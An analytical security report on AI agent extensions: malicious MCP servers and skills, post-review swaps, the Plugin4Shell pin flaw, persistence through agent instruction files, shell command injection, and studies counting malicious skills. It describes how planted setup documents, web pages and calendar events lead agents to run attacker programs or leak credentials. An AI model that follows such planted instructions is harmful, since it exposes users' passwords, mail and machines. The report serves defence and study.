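In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an MCP server called postmark-mcp was copying its users' email to an outside address. The server was an npm package for sending mail through the email service Postmark, which had not published the package. Earlier versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied every message to that address.

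The update kept the server's name and purpose, and sending email was within the server's declared scope. Asking the user to confirm each message would probably not have helped, because the server added the extra recipient after the agent had made its call. This was an ordinary package attack that didn't have to influence the model, and the usual defence of pinning an earlier version works against it.

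This defence isn't available for a remote MCP server, because the provider can change the code on its own computer without sending the user anything. A host could hash the server's tool descriptions and warn the user when they change. That would catch a newly poisoned description, but a remote server could start copying email without changing its descriptions.

### Skills that turned malicious after people installed them

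An attacker can also publish a harmless extension, let it become popular and change it later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs such a campaign on skills.sh, a skill registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. On 2 July 2026, the attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub account with a similar name. The registry recorded the first installs on 5 July, when the skill files were still identical to the originals, so a reviewer who read them that day would have had no reason to object.

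On 11 July the attacker put the same malicious setup document in seven places in the repository. The registry's list of trending skills that day showed 46,600 installs across six of the attacker's skills. The skills kept their names and install counts when their files changed from clean to malicious. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the content can change after it is checked and before someone uses it.

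The main skill files still described legitimate work. They sent the agent to the setup document only when Paperclip needed installing, and some did so by referring the agent to another skill. The document directed the agent to install the attacker's copy of Paperclip and run a program from the attacker's server. On a Mac or Linux computer, this program searched 127 places for passwords and access keys. Because the program came from the server each time, the attacker could replace it without changing the skills again.

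A host that had pinned the commit of 5 July would have kept the clean skill files, but one that first pinned the skills after 11 July would have kept the malicious versions.

The attacker also published two packages on PyPI. Researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks. One campaign can't establish that malware always takes longer to find on skill registries, but package registries have had many more years to attract people who look for it. Zenity Labs found the skills on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from the researchers.

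The public source code of one of the PyPI packages was a decoy. The package's automated workflow fetched a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand and published that instead, using the same kind of identity check as trusted publishing. The check correctly identified the workflow that had published the package, but it did not verify that the package matched the source.

The campaign's total of more than 1.7 million installs, which Li and colleagues also cite, is the sum of the counters for a whole family of skills. It doesn't measure the number of victims, because Vercel counts installs rather than users, so someone who installed several of the skills counts several times, and because counting began while the files were still clean. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the campaign affected.

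### A documentation page that changed after review

The security company AIR tested whether a skill could become harmful without any change to its files. Its skill, brand-landingpage, was presented as a way to design a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious line in the skill file. The setup steps sent the agent to the Stitch documentation at an address that belonged to AIR, not Google, told it to treat that documentation as authoritative, and had it install whatever was missing without bothering the user. The address was the only thing wrong. As Hoppe points out, an honest author could write the same steps for a new tool.

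After the skill had passed its security checks, AIR changed the page the skill linked to. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill itself contained no malicious code. The switch would not have changed the hash of the skill's folder or its commit identifier, so pinning the skill would have given users no extra protection.

A reviewer can check a link by looking up who owns the website, though few people would do so for every link in a skill. Hoppe is therefore a little too pessimistic in thinking that anyone who didn't already know Stitch's real address had no chance of noticing that the link was wrong. Even if a link is correct, the page it leads to may change after approval. To guarantee that the content stays the same, a reviewer has to copy the page into the skill's folder, where the hash covers it, and accept that the copy will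 go out of date.

AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents through a popular marketplace and an Instagram advertisement. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill collected only each user's email address, by design. In a later article, *Plugin4Shell*, AIR writes that it "seized control of over 26,000 agents". The test doesn't support so strong a claim, because agents that passed on an email address might have refused to do something plainly destructive. The experiment is better evidence that a skill can change after review than of how much damage this one could have done to those users.

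### Pins that the agents did not check

*Plugin4Shell* is AIR's name for a flaw in how four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) installed plugins of the newer kind, which bundle skills and other components. The flaw concerns users who had pinned their extensions. A marketplace can list each plugin with the identifier of the commit its reviewers approved. AIR found that the agents requested this commit but never checked which commit they received.

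The Next Web's *A single git trick beat the safety lock* (2026) explains how pinning a plugin to a commit could fail. Git allows a branch name to look exactly like a commit's identifier, and when the two match, Git may choose the branch. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use this to substitute other files, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a different flaw with the same result. To fix this, the agent needs only to compare the commit it actually has with the pin after fetching the files, and stop if they differ.

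The attacker first needs control of the plugin's repository, either by writing the plugin or by taking over someone else's. AIR says takeovers are common and that it found 925 skills hijacked this way, affecting 134,000 agents. These are the company's own figures, and it sells protection against such attacks.

The repository's host must also permit the misleading branch name. GitHub rejects such names, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so existing users can receive the substituted files without doing anything. The marketplace must first accept an update and move its pin to a new commit.

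AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with what the vendors had published. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June, but none of the nine release notes mentions it. OpenAI's changelog for Codex 0.146.0 lists the new check. Digital Matters found no corresponding change for Copilot by late September, although GitHub's documentation described pinned installations as immune to branch changes.

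GitHub replied that its platform blocks branches and tags that imitate commit identifiers. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' objection that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and will not fix it, and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity. According to Help Net Security, Antigravity was built without the pinning system that the attack exploits. Moving to Antigravity therefore avoids this flaw, but it doesn't give users a working pin.

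AIR argues that marketplaces can't fully solve the problem, because the agent itself uses the pin to install files on the user's computer. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would exclude other hosting services that the agents support and wouldn't help Gemini CLI users. An assessor who finds a pin in a marketplace's catalogue therefore has to check which agent, and which version of it, will install the plugin.

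### What remains after removal

Removing an extension from a registry stops new installs from there but leaves the copies on users' machines. After the skills.sh campaign, Zenity Labs warned that the instructions might survive in other repositories, in catalogues that collect skills from several sources and on users' computers. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that anyone who had installed the skills would have to delete them by hand. Help Net Security describes AIR's test skill as "pulled" after it had spread, but Hoppe still found the file on GitHub on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. It may have disappeared from one catalogue and stayed in another.

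Hashes can help find identical copies of a malicious file. The seven copies of the malicious Paperclip setup document were identical, so a search for the hash of one would have found all seven. The search would miss a copy with any change, even a corrected spelling mistake.

Deleting every copy of a skill may not undo what it did. Text the agent has already read stays in the context until the session ends or the host discards it. The bookkeeper should therefore close any session that used the skill before she trusts the agent with other work.

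Text can also persist between sessions. Many coding agents start every session by reading an instruction file, called CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in Codex, where users keep lasting preferences such as how to name files. Firmis' *Codex Plugins*, a software vendor's security guide, warns that a plugin has to write to AGENTS.md only once to affect later sessions. Li and colleagues treat this kind of persistence, through memory and configuration files, as a separate threat category.

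Suppose the invoice-filing skill adds a rule to the bookkeeper's standing instructions that all payment requests should use the bank details on a certain web page. She deletes the skill in June. When she asks the agent to prepare a payment in July, it follows the rule because the rule looks like one of her own preferences. A scan of her installed extensions would find nothing, since the skill is gone.

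Settings files create a similar problem with code. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes malware from the Shai-Hulud family of self-spreading programs that added commands to Claude Code's settings. The host ran these commands at the start of every session, even after the user had uninstalled the package that added them. Trent is a commentator summarizing other people's findings, but the mechanism is plausible because the host's settings are not part of the package. Ordinary malware has long used a computer's startup settings in the same way. Standing instructions are another place to look, and they are harder to check because a harmful rule may be an ordinary sentence.

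As with packages, removing a malicious skill doesn't recover stolen passwords. Zenity Labs advises treating the agent and its computer as compromised if the malicious program ran, and replacing any accessible credentials if nobody can rule that out. Someone who installed a skill but never triggered its setup document may have lost nothing, but it can be hard to tell whether the program ran unless the host keeps a detailed record of the agent's actions.

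The firm can make an extension's leftover changes easier to find by saving copies of the standing instructions and host settings before installing it. After removing the extension, the reviewer can compare the current files with those copies and look for lines that nobody at the firm wrote.

### What a content hash leaves open

Checking a hash of a skill's whole folder at every installation and update shows whether the files are the ones the reviewer read. This check does not cover other changes, which need separate measures.

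| What could change | Does the folder's hash reveal it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, scripts and reference files | Yes | Nothing, if the host stops when the hash differs |
| Dependencies | No, unless the folder contains them | A lock file that covers the whole tree and includes hashes |
| Web pages that the agent reads | No | Copies in the folder, or no access to the pages |
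| Another skill that this one refers to | No | A separate review and hash |
| Code on a remote MCP server | No | Limits on the data and authority that the server receives |
| Standing instructions and host settings | No | Saved copies for comparison |
| The host or the model | No | A record of their versions, and new tests after major changes |

Like a lock file, a hash also can't show that the reviewer's judgement was right.

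### Pinning and missed fixes

Pinning an extension to one version blocks fixes as well as malicious updates, as He and colleagues found on npm, so a firm that pins its extensions needs a way to learn about fixes.

Users can't always rely on security announcements to tell them when to update. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, that allowed a malicious remote MCP server to run code on a user's Windows computer. The company behind OpenCode told the researchers that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. It fixed the flaw on 28 September 2026 anyway, but published neither a CVE nor a security advisory. Vulnerability scanners therefore had no published entry to match, and a firm that waited for a warning before updating would have remained exposed. Anthropic's unannounced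 fix for Plugin4Shell left cautious users with the same problem.

Both of these flaws were in hosts, and there is a good case for updating hosts automatically even if a firm pins its extensions. A flaw in the host can defeat every pin, as Plugin4Shell did, and only a new version of the host can repair it. The firm also already has to trust the host's developer, whereas each additional extension may come from another developer it doesn't know. Automatic updates would still expose the firm if an attacker took over the host's release process.

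One compromise is to wait a few days before accepting a new release of an extension. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions of axios and Nx, which stayed on npm for only a few hours. It wouldn't have stopped the skills.sh campaign, which went unnoticed for three weeks, or codexui-android, which stole tokens for a month. The wait also leaves every user exposed for three more days after each security fix.

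The safer alternative is to review the changes in each update. If the bookkeeper's firm has 20 extensions, each updated once a month, and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 60 hours a year. A small firm is unlikely to keep this up, so it would do better to install fewer extensions and spend its review time where it matters most.

A skill that contains only text and never uses the internet rarely needs an urgent security fix, so pinning it carries little risk. An MCP server that processes files from strangers may need fixes quickly, and a long delay could be more dangerous than the update. For either kind, the reviewer can usually approve a spelling correction at a glance. An update that adds a web address, a script, a dependency or a pre-approved tool needs the same review as a new extension.

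## Flaws in extensions written in good faith

An extension written by an honest author and unchanged since review can still let an attacker run code on the user's machine. The attacker needs only a flaw in the extension and some control over what the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The package model's fifth assumption, that a developer writes the calls into a component, doesn't hold here. The agent's language model writes the calls into an extension at run time, and it may copy part of a call from a stranger's PDF.

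### How the agent builds a call

In invoice-filing's instruction file, the author tells the agent to move each PDF to the supplier's folder, but the supplier's name comes from the PDF. The script prints the name, the host adds it to the context, and the model writes a command line that contains it. The host then passes the line to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

Shells use special characters to mark command substitution, in which the shell runs the enclosed text as a command and puts the result into the line. If the "supplier's name" contains a command in this notation and the model copies it without suitable quotation marks, the shell runs the attacker's command before it moves any file, even if nothing in invoice-filing is wrong.

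The skill's own code can also contain the flaw. The model may pass the name safely to a script, which then builds a new command line from it and starts a second shell. Security engineers describe such a flaw as a flow of data from a source, where outside input enters, to a sink, an operation where that input can cause harm. A sanitiser is a check between the two that makes the input harmless.

Li and colleagues write A(c) for the command that an agent A builds from content c. On the agent-shell path, an attacker's planted command runs while the shell interprets A(c). On the skill-sink path, it runs at a sink inside the skill. Both paths can cause the user the same harm, but only the skill-sink path involves a flaw in the skill that a reviewer could find.

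According to *MCPGuard* (2025), MCP servers typically pass the parameters a model generates straight to the underlying tools, which can easily lead to command injection, where input meant as data runs as a command. This can happen even though the model calls the server with named parameters and doesn't have to write a command line.

### Flaws in Anthropic's own extensions

Experienced developers make these mistakes too. Koi's *PromptJacking* describes one that Anthropic made in three of its extensions for Claude Desktop, which connected the agent to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. The extensions had more than 350,000 downloads and ran outside any sandbox. The Chrome extension inserted the web address it received into a small script without escaping special characters, so a crafted address could add commands to the script. For example, if a user asked Claude where to play a sport in Brooklyn,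 a page in the search results could tell Claude to open such an address.

Koi reported the flaws in July 2025. Anthropic rated their severity 8.9 out of 10 and finished fixing them in August. Koi published its report on 5 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports three more flaws, in a server that lets agents work with Git repositories. The user could configure the server for one repository, but the server never checked the path in a call against that setting, so the model could open any other repository on the computer. An attacker could also run code by combining the flaws with a second server that could write files. Cyata reported the flaws to Anthropic in June 2025. Anthropic at first classed the report as only informative, then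 fixed the flaws in December.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common such flaws are in MCP servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, and *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 24 genuine cases among 119 CVE records. Keyword searches are unreliable here because "MCP" has other meanings. The 24 cases were mostly command injection, unauthorised file paths and remote code execution. Both papers count only reported flaws, so they show which kinds occur but not how many servers have them.

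### A study of every skill on ClawHub

Li and colleagues tried to measure such flaws across a whole registry. They screened all 48,682 skills on ClawHub with automatic detectors, then manually reviewed all 3,428 cases that the four main detectors flagged. They tested some of the flagged skills in a sandbox and others with a live agent. The study covers five exposure points, two of which packages also have.

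| Exposure point | Also found in packages? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| A dependency with a known flaw | Yes | 1,555 skills, 47 of them with a reachable flaw |
| A flaw in the skill's own code | Yes | 315 skills confirmed |
| A risky install instruction that the agent reads | No | About 910 skills |
| A credential that the skill prints into the context | No | 22 skills confirmed, perhaps 125 more |
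| The agent's own shell | No | Planted content ran in 97 of 200 sampled skills, almost always here |

One researcher labelled all 3,428 cases, and another independently labelled a sample of each detector's cases. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.62 for flaws in the skills' own code to 1.0 for printed credentials and for instructions to download a script and run it immediately. Many disagreements over code were about whether the agent or the person running it sets a certain value, which determines whether an attacker could influence that value. The confirmed counts are lower bounds because the code detector covered only Python and JavaScript.

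The detector flagged 848 skills for possible flaws in their own code, and the review confirmed that 315 had an exploitable path from the agent's input to a sink. One of them sends excerpts from an e-book to a language model, asks for a Python function that scans the chapters, and runs whatever the model returns. An instruction hidden in the book could therefore change the code that runs on the reader's computer, even though the skill is working as designed.

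In 81 of the flagged skills, SKILL.md includes instructions for the agent to pass content from users or outside sources to the vulnerable script.

### Flaws already known at publication

The scan could determine exact dependency versions for 3,128 skills, and 49.6% of these used a version with a known CVE. Of the affected skills, 78.3% already had at least one such flaw on the day of publication. Li and colleagues call these skills "born vulnerable" and contrast them with npm packages, most of which become vulnerable when someone later discovers a flaw. The npm comparison draws on *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which found that about 93% of flaws entered a dependency tree before anyone had disclosed them.

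This contrast is weaker than it looks because the npm figure counts each flaw in each dependency tree separately. Counted that way, 58.5% of the flaws in skills were public when the author published the skill, compared with about 7% in npm. The gap is much smaller if one counts packages instead. Counts from Liu and colleagues imply that about half of the npm versions ever affected by a known flaw (10,320 of some 20,600) already had one at release. The share for skills is 78.3%, or 57.1% if only versions that the author pinned count.

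The skills format was also about five months old when Li and colleagues copied the registry, so new flaws had had little time to become public. In npm, half of vulnerabilities take about 71 months or more to become public after the first affected version appears, according to *Original Sin of npm* (2026).

A few authors also strongly affect the counts. Of 1,350 exact Python pins to a vulnerable version, 1,092 came from one list of 127 packages that a single author copied into 40 skills. The list recorded every package installed in an operating system's Python environment, whether or not the skills needed it.

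It's clearer that authors could have avoided these versions. The flaws had been public for a median of 676 days when the skill appeared, and a fixed release existed in 98.6% of cases. Six months after the first scan, 88.7% of the flaws whose status the researchers could determine were still there, and authors had upgraded or removed the dependency in only 1.7% of cases. More than half of the affected skills had released a new version during that time, which means many authors were maintaining their skills but had left the old dependencies in place.

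### How many of the flaws an attacker can reach

Attackers can't reach most of the dependency flaws. Li and colleagues found 21,012 pairs of a skill and a CVE, but the skill imported the affected package at runtime in only 5,139 of them. In the rest, the package was there for development or testing, or the author had declared it but never used it. The researchers then recorded which function contained each flaw and what input would trigger it, and looked for a route from the agent's input to that function. They found such a route in 47 of the 1,555 affected skills (3.0%).

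Even these 47 are mostly less serious than "reachable" suggests. Fifteen involve a flaw in a web-request library that leaks passwords only if the computer has a particular file. Only five have the kinds of flaw most useful to someone attacking through an agent, such as one that lets the attacker run code or read files outside the permitted folder.

Checking reachability also reduces alerts for ordinary software. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) checked 121 reported vulnerabilities in 12 popular Go projects and kept only 31. The analysis worked there because Go's vulnerability database names the affected functions. Most advisories elsewhere don't list them in machine-readable form, so someone has to look them up.

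A verdict of "not reachable" can be wrong, and it gives people a reason to stop looking. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) checked such verdicts by running Python programs, and found that some functions classified as unreachable did run. Automatic tools miss some indirect calls in Python code. Li and colleagues made the final decision by hand, and a second researcher agreed in 49 of 50 sampled cases, which makes the 3.0% more credible than a tool's output alone. But they looked for routes through the skill's own code. An agent with command-line access could also write a new script that uses the same library differently, and a review of the published files would not find that call.

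The sandbox results are consistent with the review. The researchers passed harmless test input directly to 40 flagged cases. The input triggered 21 of 22 flaws in the skills' own code, but none in 14 vulnerable dependencies. The tests don't measure how often an attacker's input would reach the vulnerable code. The researchers also chose the cases partly to cover different types of flaw, so 21 of 22 isn't a rate for all skills.

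The manual review is a better guide to which alerts to read first. A hundred alerts about a skill's own code would lead to about 37 confirmed flaws, while a hundred skills with dependency alerts would include about three with a reachable flaw. This supports the study's advice to put code alerts first.

### Install instructions and printed credentials

A scanner that checks only the installer will miss most risky install instructions. Li and colleagues estimate that about 40 skills have a risky instruction in an installer file, while about 910 have one somewhere in SKILL.md. A typical instruction tells the agent to download a script from a website and run it immediately, so nobody reads the script first. Many honest projects offer this as a convenience. The study didn't measure how often agents run these commands, so the 910 skills carry this risk but aren't known to have caused harm.

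Simple text searches exaggerate the problem. The study's search patterns matched 3,440 SKILL.md files, but nearly two thirds of the matches came from a pattern meant to detect exposed secrets, which mostly found security warnings and placeholders. Matches for commands that download and immediately run a script were genuine 95.0% of the time under an installation heading, compared with 48.2% elsewhere in the file.

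Printing credentials is risky because the host copies a script's output into the context. Suppose invoice-filing's developer had left in a line, added for testing, that prints the password for an accounting service. An ordinary program would show the password on the bookkeeper's screen, but an agent keeps it in the conversation, where an instruction hidden in the next PDF could lead the model to email it to someone.

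Estimates of how often this happens differ widely. Li and colleagues confirmed 22 skills that print a real secret and estimate about 125 more, which together make up 0.3% of ClawHub. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills from another registry, SkillsMP, and found that 352 (2.1%) exposed information through printed output and similar channels. They ran the suspicious skills in Claude Code with fake credentials, which can reveal secrets that appear only at run time. Their category also seems broader, since it includes sensitive values such as user IDs. These channels accounted for 73.5% of the unintentional leaks they found, which is a share of leaks rather than of skills.

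Credentials written directly into a skill's files, such as passwords, are hard to withdraw. Chen and colleagues found that after skill authors removed credentials from their own repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies. The author therefore has to revoke the credential as well as delete it.

### Why planted content ran in 97 of 200 skills

Li and colleagues randomly selected 200 skills whose own code had been flagged, to test what an agent would do with planted content. They gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini a tool that ran commands through a shell. In some trials, the content that the agent processed had a harmless test command in one of its fields. In others, the content also told the agent to pass that field on unchanged.

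| What happened | Skills |
|---|---|
| The test command ran at the skill's own flaw | 10 |
| It ran elsewhere, in nearly every case in the agent's shell | 87 |
| The input reached the sink, but a missing library stopped the command | 18 |
| A check inside the skill blocked it | 18 |
| The agent never got the input to the sink | 67 |

The test command ran in 97 skills. In 95 of these, the model had copied the command substitution into its own command line without quotation marks, so the shell ran it before the skill started, regardless of the quality of the skill's code. The manual review had already found that the flag was a false alarm for 56 of the 97 skills.

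The researchers then repeated the 97 successful attacks with and without a shell. Without one, the agent named a program and passed it separate arguments. In invoice-filing, it would name the program that moves files and pass the names of the PDF and the folder as two pieces of text. With no shell to interpret the text, a command hidden in the supplier's name would only become part of the folder's name.

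Of the 97 attacks, 92 worked again with the shell and 10 worked without it. In all of those 10, the review had confirmed a flaw in the skill's code. Removing the shell can't stop these attacks because the skill itself treats the argument as code.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend that hosts run a skill's documented commands without a shell. This seems worthwhile, since one change to the host protects users of every skill. Removing the shell altogether would be harder, because agents also use it for ordinary work such as combining several programs.

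Passing arguments separately would still leave some flaws open, as two of the cases in Anthropic's products show. One of the flaws in the Git server, CVE-2025-68144, let an attacker overwrite a file by supplying a value that begins with a hyphen, which Git reads as an option. According to *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the corrected server rejects these values and checks that the remaining ones refer to something in the repository. Separate arguments would probably not have prevented the attack, because Git would still have read the value as an option.

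The agent can also carry a planted instruction from one extension to another extension that is designed to run commands. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a calendar event that could lead Claude to run code through a local extension after the user had asked it only to "take care of it". LayerX, a security company, gave the problem the maximum severity score and reports that Anthropic decided not to fix it at the time. TechRepublic's *10K Claude Desktop Users Exposed by Zero-Click Vulnerability* distinguishes this from a classic injection bug because the unsafe step was the model's choice of which extensions to combine. This is another confused deputy problem, and reviewers might find nothing to correct in either extension's code.

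The model sometimes removes planted commands, but not reliably. In a pilot study of 18 skills, it rewrote fields such as the name of a city, and the planted command never ran in those trials. But it passed on web addresses and dates unchanged, and an explicit instruction in the content could override the rewriting. Li and colleagues suggest checking the input where it enters the skill. The invoice-filing script could compare each supplier's name with the bookkeeper's list before printing it for the agent.

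### How far the live test applies

Li and colleagues tested only skills that their detector had flagged, all from one registry, so the 48.5% success rate doesn't mean that planted content would run in half of all skills. The agent's shell could cause the same problem with an unflagged skill that takes an argument from outside content, but the researchers didn't test any.

GPT-4o-mini is also an old and fairly weak model. The researchers tried the stronger GPT-4o on five skills, and it refused values that were recognisably code but not those that looked like ordinary arguments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 more recent models with planted content. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't comparable with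 the 48.5%, which counts a skill if any of several trials worked, but they suggest it would be lower with a better model. In *SkillAttack* (2026), Duan, Tian and colleagues exploited between 9% and 26% of 100 popular, unmodified ClawHub skills with ten newer models, though their attacker wrote the user's request and so had more control than someone who can only plant text in a document.

The results without a shell should depend less on the model, because a program that receives separate arguments doesn't interpret them as commands, whichever model supplied them. The share of skills with an exploitable flaw of their own (10 of 200) is less certain, because the 18 skills with a missing library might have added to it and a more careful model might have reduced it.

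### What a dependency alert tells an assessor

A dependency alert means that an advisory covers the version listed in the extension's files, or the version the scanner chose when the author named none. The assessor still has to find out whether the flaw matters in this extension. Suppose a scanner reports that the PDF library in invoice-filing loops endlessly when it reads certain files. A flaw of this kind was one of three that accounted for most of the reachable cases on ClawHub.

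| Question | ClawHub as a whole | Invoice-filing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the skill load the package when it runs? | In 24% of pairs of a skill and a CVE | Yes, for every invoice |
| Can an attacker's input reach the flawed function? | In 3.0% of affected skills | Yes, if the flaw is in the function that reads the PDF, since anyone can send an invoice |
| Does the attack need anything else? | 15 of the 47 reachable cases need a particular file | No |
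| What would the attacker gain? | Rarely the ability to run code | The script would hang |

This flaw is reachable but not very harmful, since the bookkeeper would only have to stop the script and remove one PDF. A flaw in the same function that let an attacker run code would be urgent, because every supplier's invoice goes through that function. In either case, updating the library may well take less time than answering all four questions, if the skill still works afterwards.

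A skill without alerts isn't necessarily safe. Li and colleagues could scan the dependencies of only 3,188 skills, or 6.5% of ClawHub, because the others had no file the scanner could use. If invoice-filing names its PDF library only in a comment at the top of its script, the scanner would skip it. An assessor should check that the scanner found dependencies to scan before relying on an empty report. Even a complete dependency scan doesn't check the author's own code, and in the ClawHub study only 3 of the 381 skills with a confirmed dependency flaw, code flaw or printed credential had more than one of these.

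## How many extensions are harmful, and how well scanners find them

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.1% of skills in two registries in December 2025 had at least one risky pattern, such as a dependency with no fixed version. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered the same registries in January 2026 but counted only skills that the researchers had run and confirmed as malicious, which made up 0.16%. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the gap comes mainly from what they counted.

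Security companies have published figures in between. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) put the share of malicious skills on ClawHub at 11.9%. A separate *ClawHavoc* report (2026) by the Chinese security company Antiy counted every malicious package in ClawHub's history. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills.

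| Study | Registry and date | Skills examined | What the researchers counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | skills.rest and SkillsMP, December 2025 | 31,132 | At least one of 14 risky patterns, deliberate or not | Rules and language models | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious behaviour | Rules and a language model, then a sandbox, then manual review | 157 (0.16%) |
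| Koi | ClawHub, around 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | Malicious skills | Audit with an AI agent, then a researcher's check | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | Malicious skills | Continued scanning | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| Antiy | ClawHub's history to 5 February 2026 | Not stated | Malicious packages, including removed ones | Malware analysis | 1,184 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Major marketplaces, early 2026 | 3,984 | Critical security issues; confirmed malicious payloads | Snyk's detection framework, then confirmation of the malicious cases | 13.4%; 76 (1.9%) |

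All of these counts are for skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* cites earlier research that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of MCP servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%.

### What the studies count as harmful

The 26.1% is a share of the 31,132 skills that the researchers analysed, out of 42,447 they collected. The most common class of problem was data exfiltration (sending data to outsiders), at 13.3%, followed by privilege escalation (gaining more access than the skill's purpose needs), at 11.8%. Prompt injection was the least common, at 0.7%. A skill can fall into one of these classes without doing harm. For example, penetration-testing skills often have to read credentials, and the scanner flagged 67.4% of skills in the security category.

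About half of the flagged skills, or 12.8% of all those analysed, had only low-severity patterns, which usually come from carelessness. Another 5.2% of all skills had patterns that the study describes as strongly suggesting malicious intent, but this group includes skills that download and run a script, as many legitimate projects do. When the researchers read the 87 riskiest skills, they found clear signs of malice in 23. The share of skills counted as harmful is therefore 26.1% if it includes every flagged skill, 5.2% if it includes only those with patterns suggesting malice, and 0.07% if it includes only those 23.

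The second study's count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum. The researchers used rules and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills. They ran each one in a sandbox with fake credentials for up to 60 seconds, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that the sandbox runs covered only 4.4% of the collection.

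The researchers later re-examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. About 2% of the sample were attacks that the sandbox had missed, which suggests about 80 missed attacks among all 4,130 and an overall rate of harmful extensions of 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds. The researchers did not establish how many of these would have done harm. If all of them were harmful, the overall rate would be about 4%.

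The 157 may also include a demonstration by other researchers, because one closely resembles the presentation skill with a backup script in the *Skill-Inject* repository. SkillsMP indexes public GitHub repositories, so a test file can easily end up among its skills.

Snyk (2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads among the 3,984 skills it studied, but the headline of its announcement gives "Prompt Injection in 36%" and "1467 Malicious Payloads". Both figures probably describe the same group of flagged skills, since 1,467 is 36.8% of 3,984. Snyk also tells readers that a skill they installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. This would be true only if people chose skills at random, because the study did not weight skills by how often people install them.

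### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub opened in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts released 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account.

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from his OpenClaw agent, and checked every finding himself. He found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used nearly identical tactics. Koi named this campaign ClawHavoc and disclosed it on 1 February.

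The skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and automatic updaters. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool. Antiy found instruction files of 500 to 700 lines, which made the skills look professional. A prerequisites section listed a helper program to install first. This program was a trojan that recorded keystrokes on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on Macs. Criminals can rent Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

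The instructions were aimed largely at people. Antiy compares the campaign to ClickFix, a type of fraud in which a web page persuades users to run a harmful command by claiming it will fix a problem. An agent with command-line access could also have followed the steps, but the attack did not depend on misleading a model.

On 3 February, an advisory on GitHub stated that maintainers had removed the skills by hand. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way to report skills, and ClawHub began hiding any skill that three different users had reported. These measures did not stop the uploads. Two days later, Antiy could still reach 60 malicious packages from one account, which had been downloaded 14,285 times in total. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake ClawHub tool that came back as a variant after its removal and was installed nearly 100 times. By 16 February,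 Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, some of which posed as security scanners.

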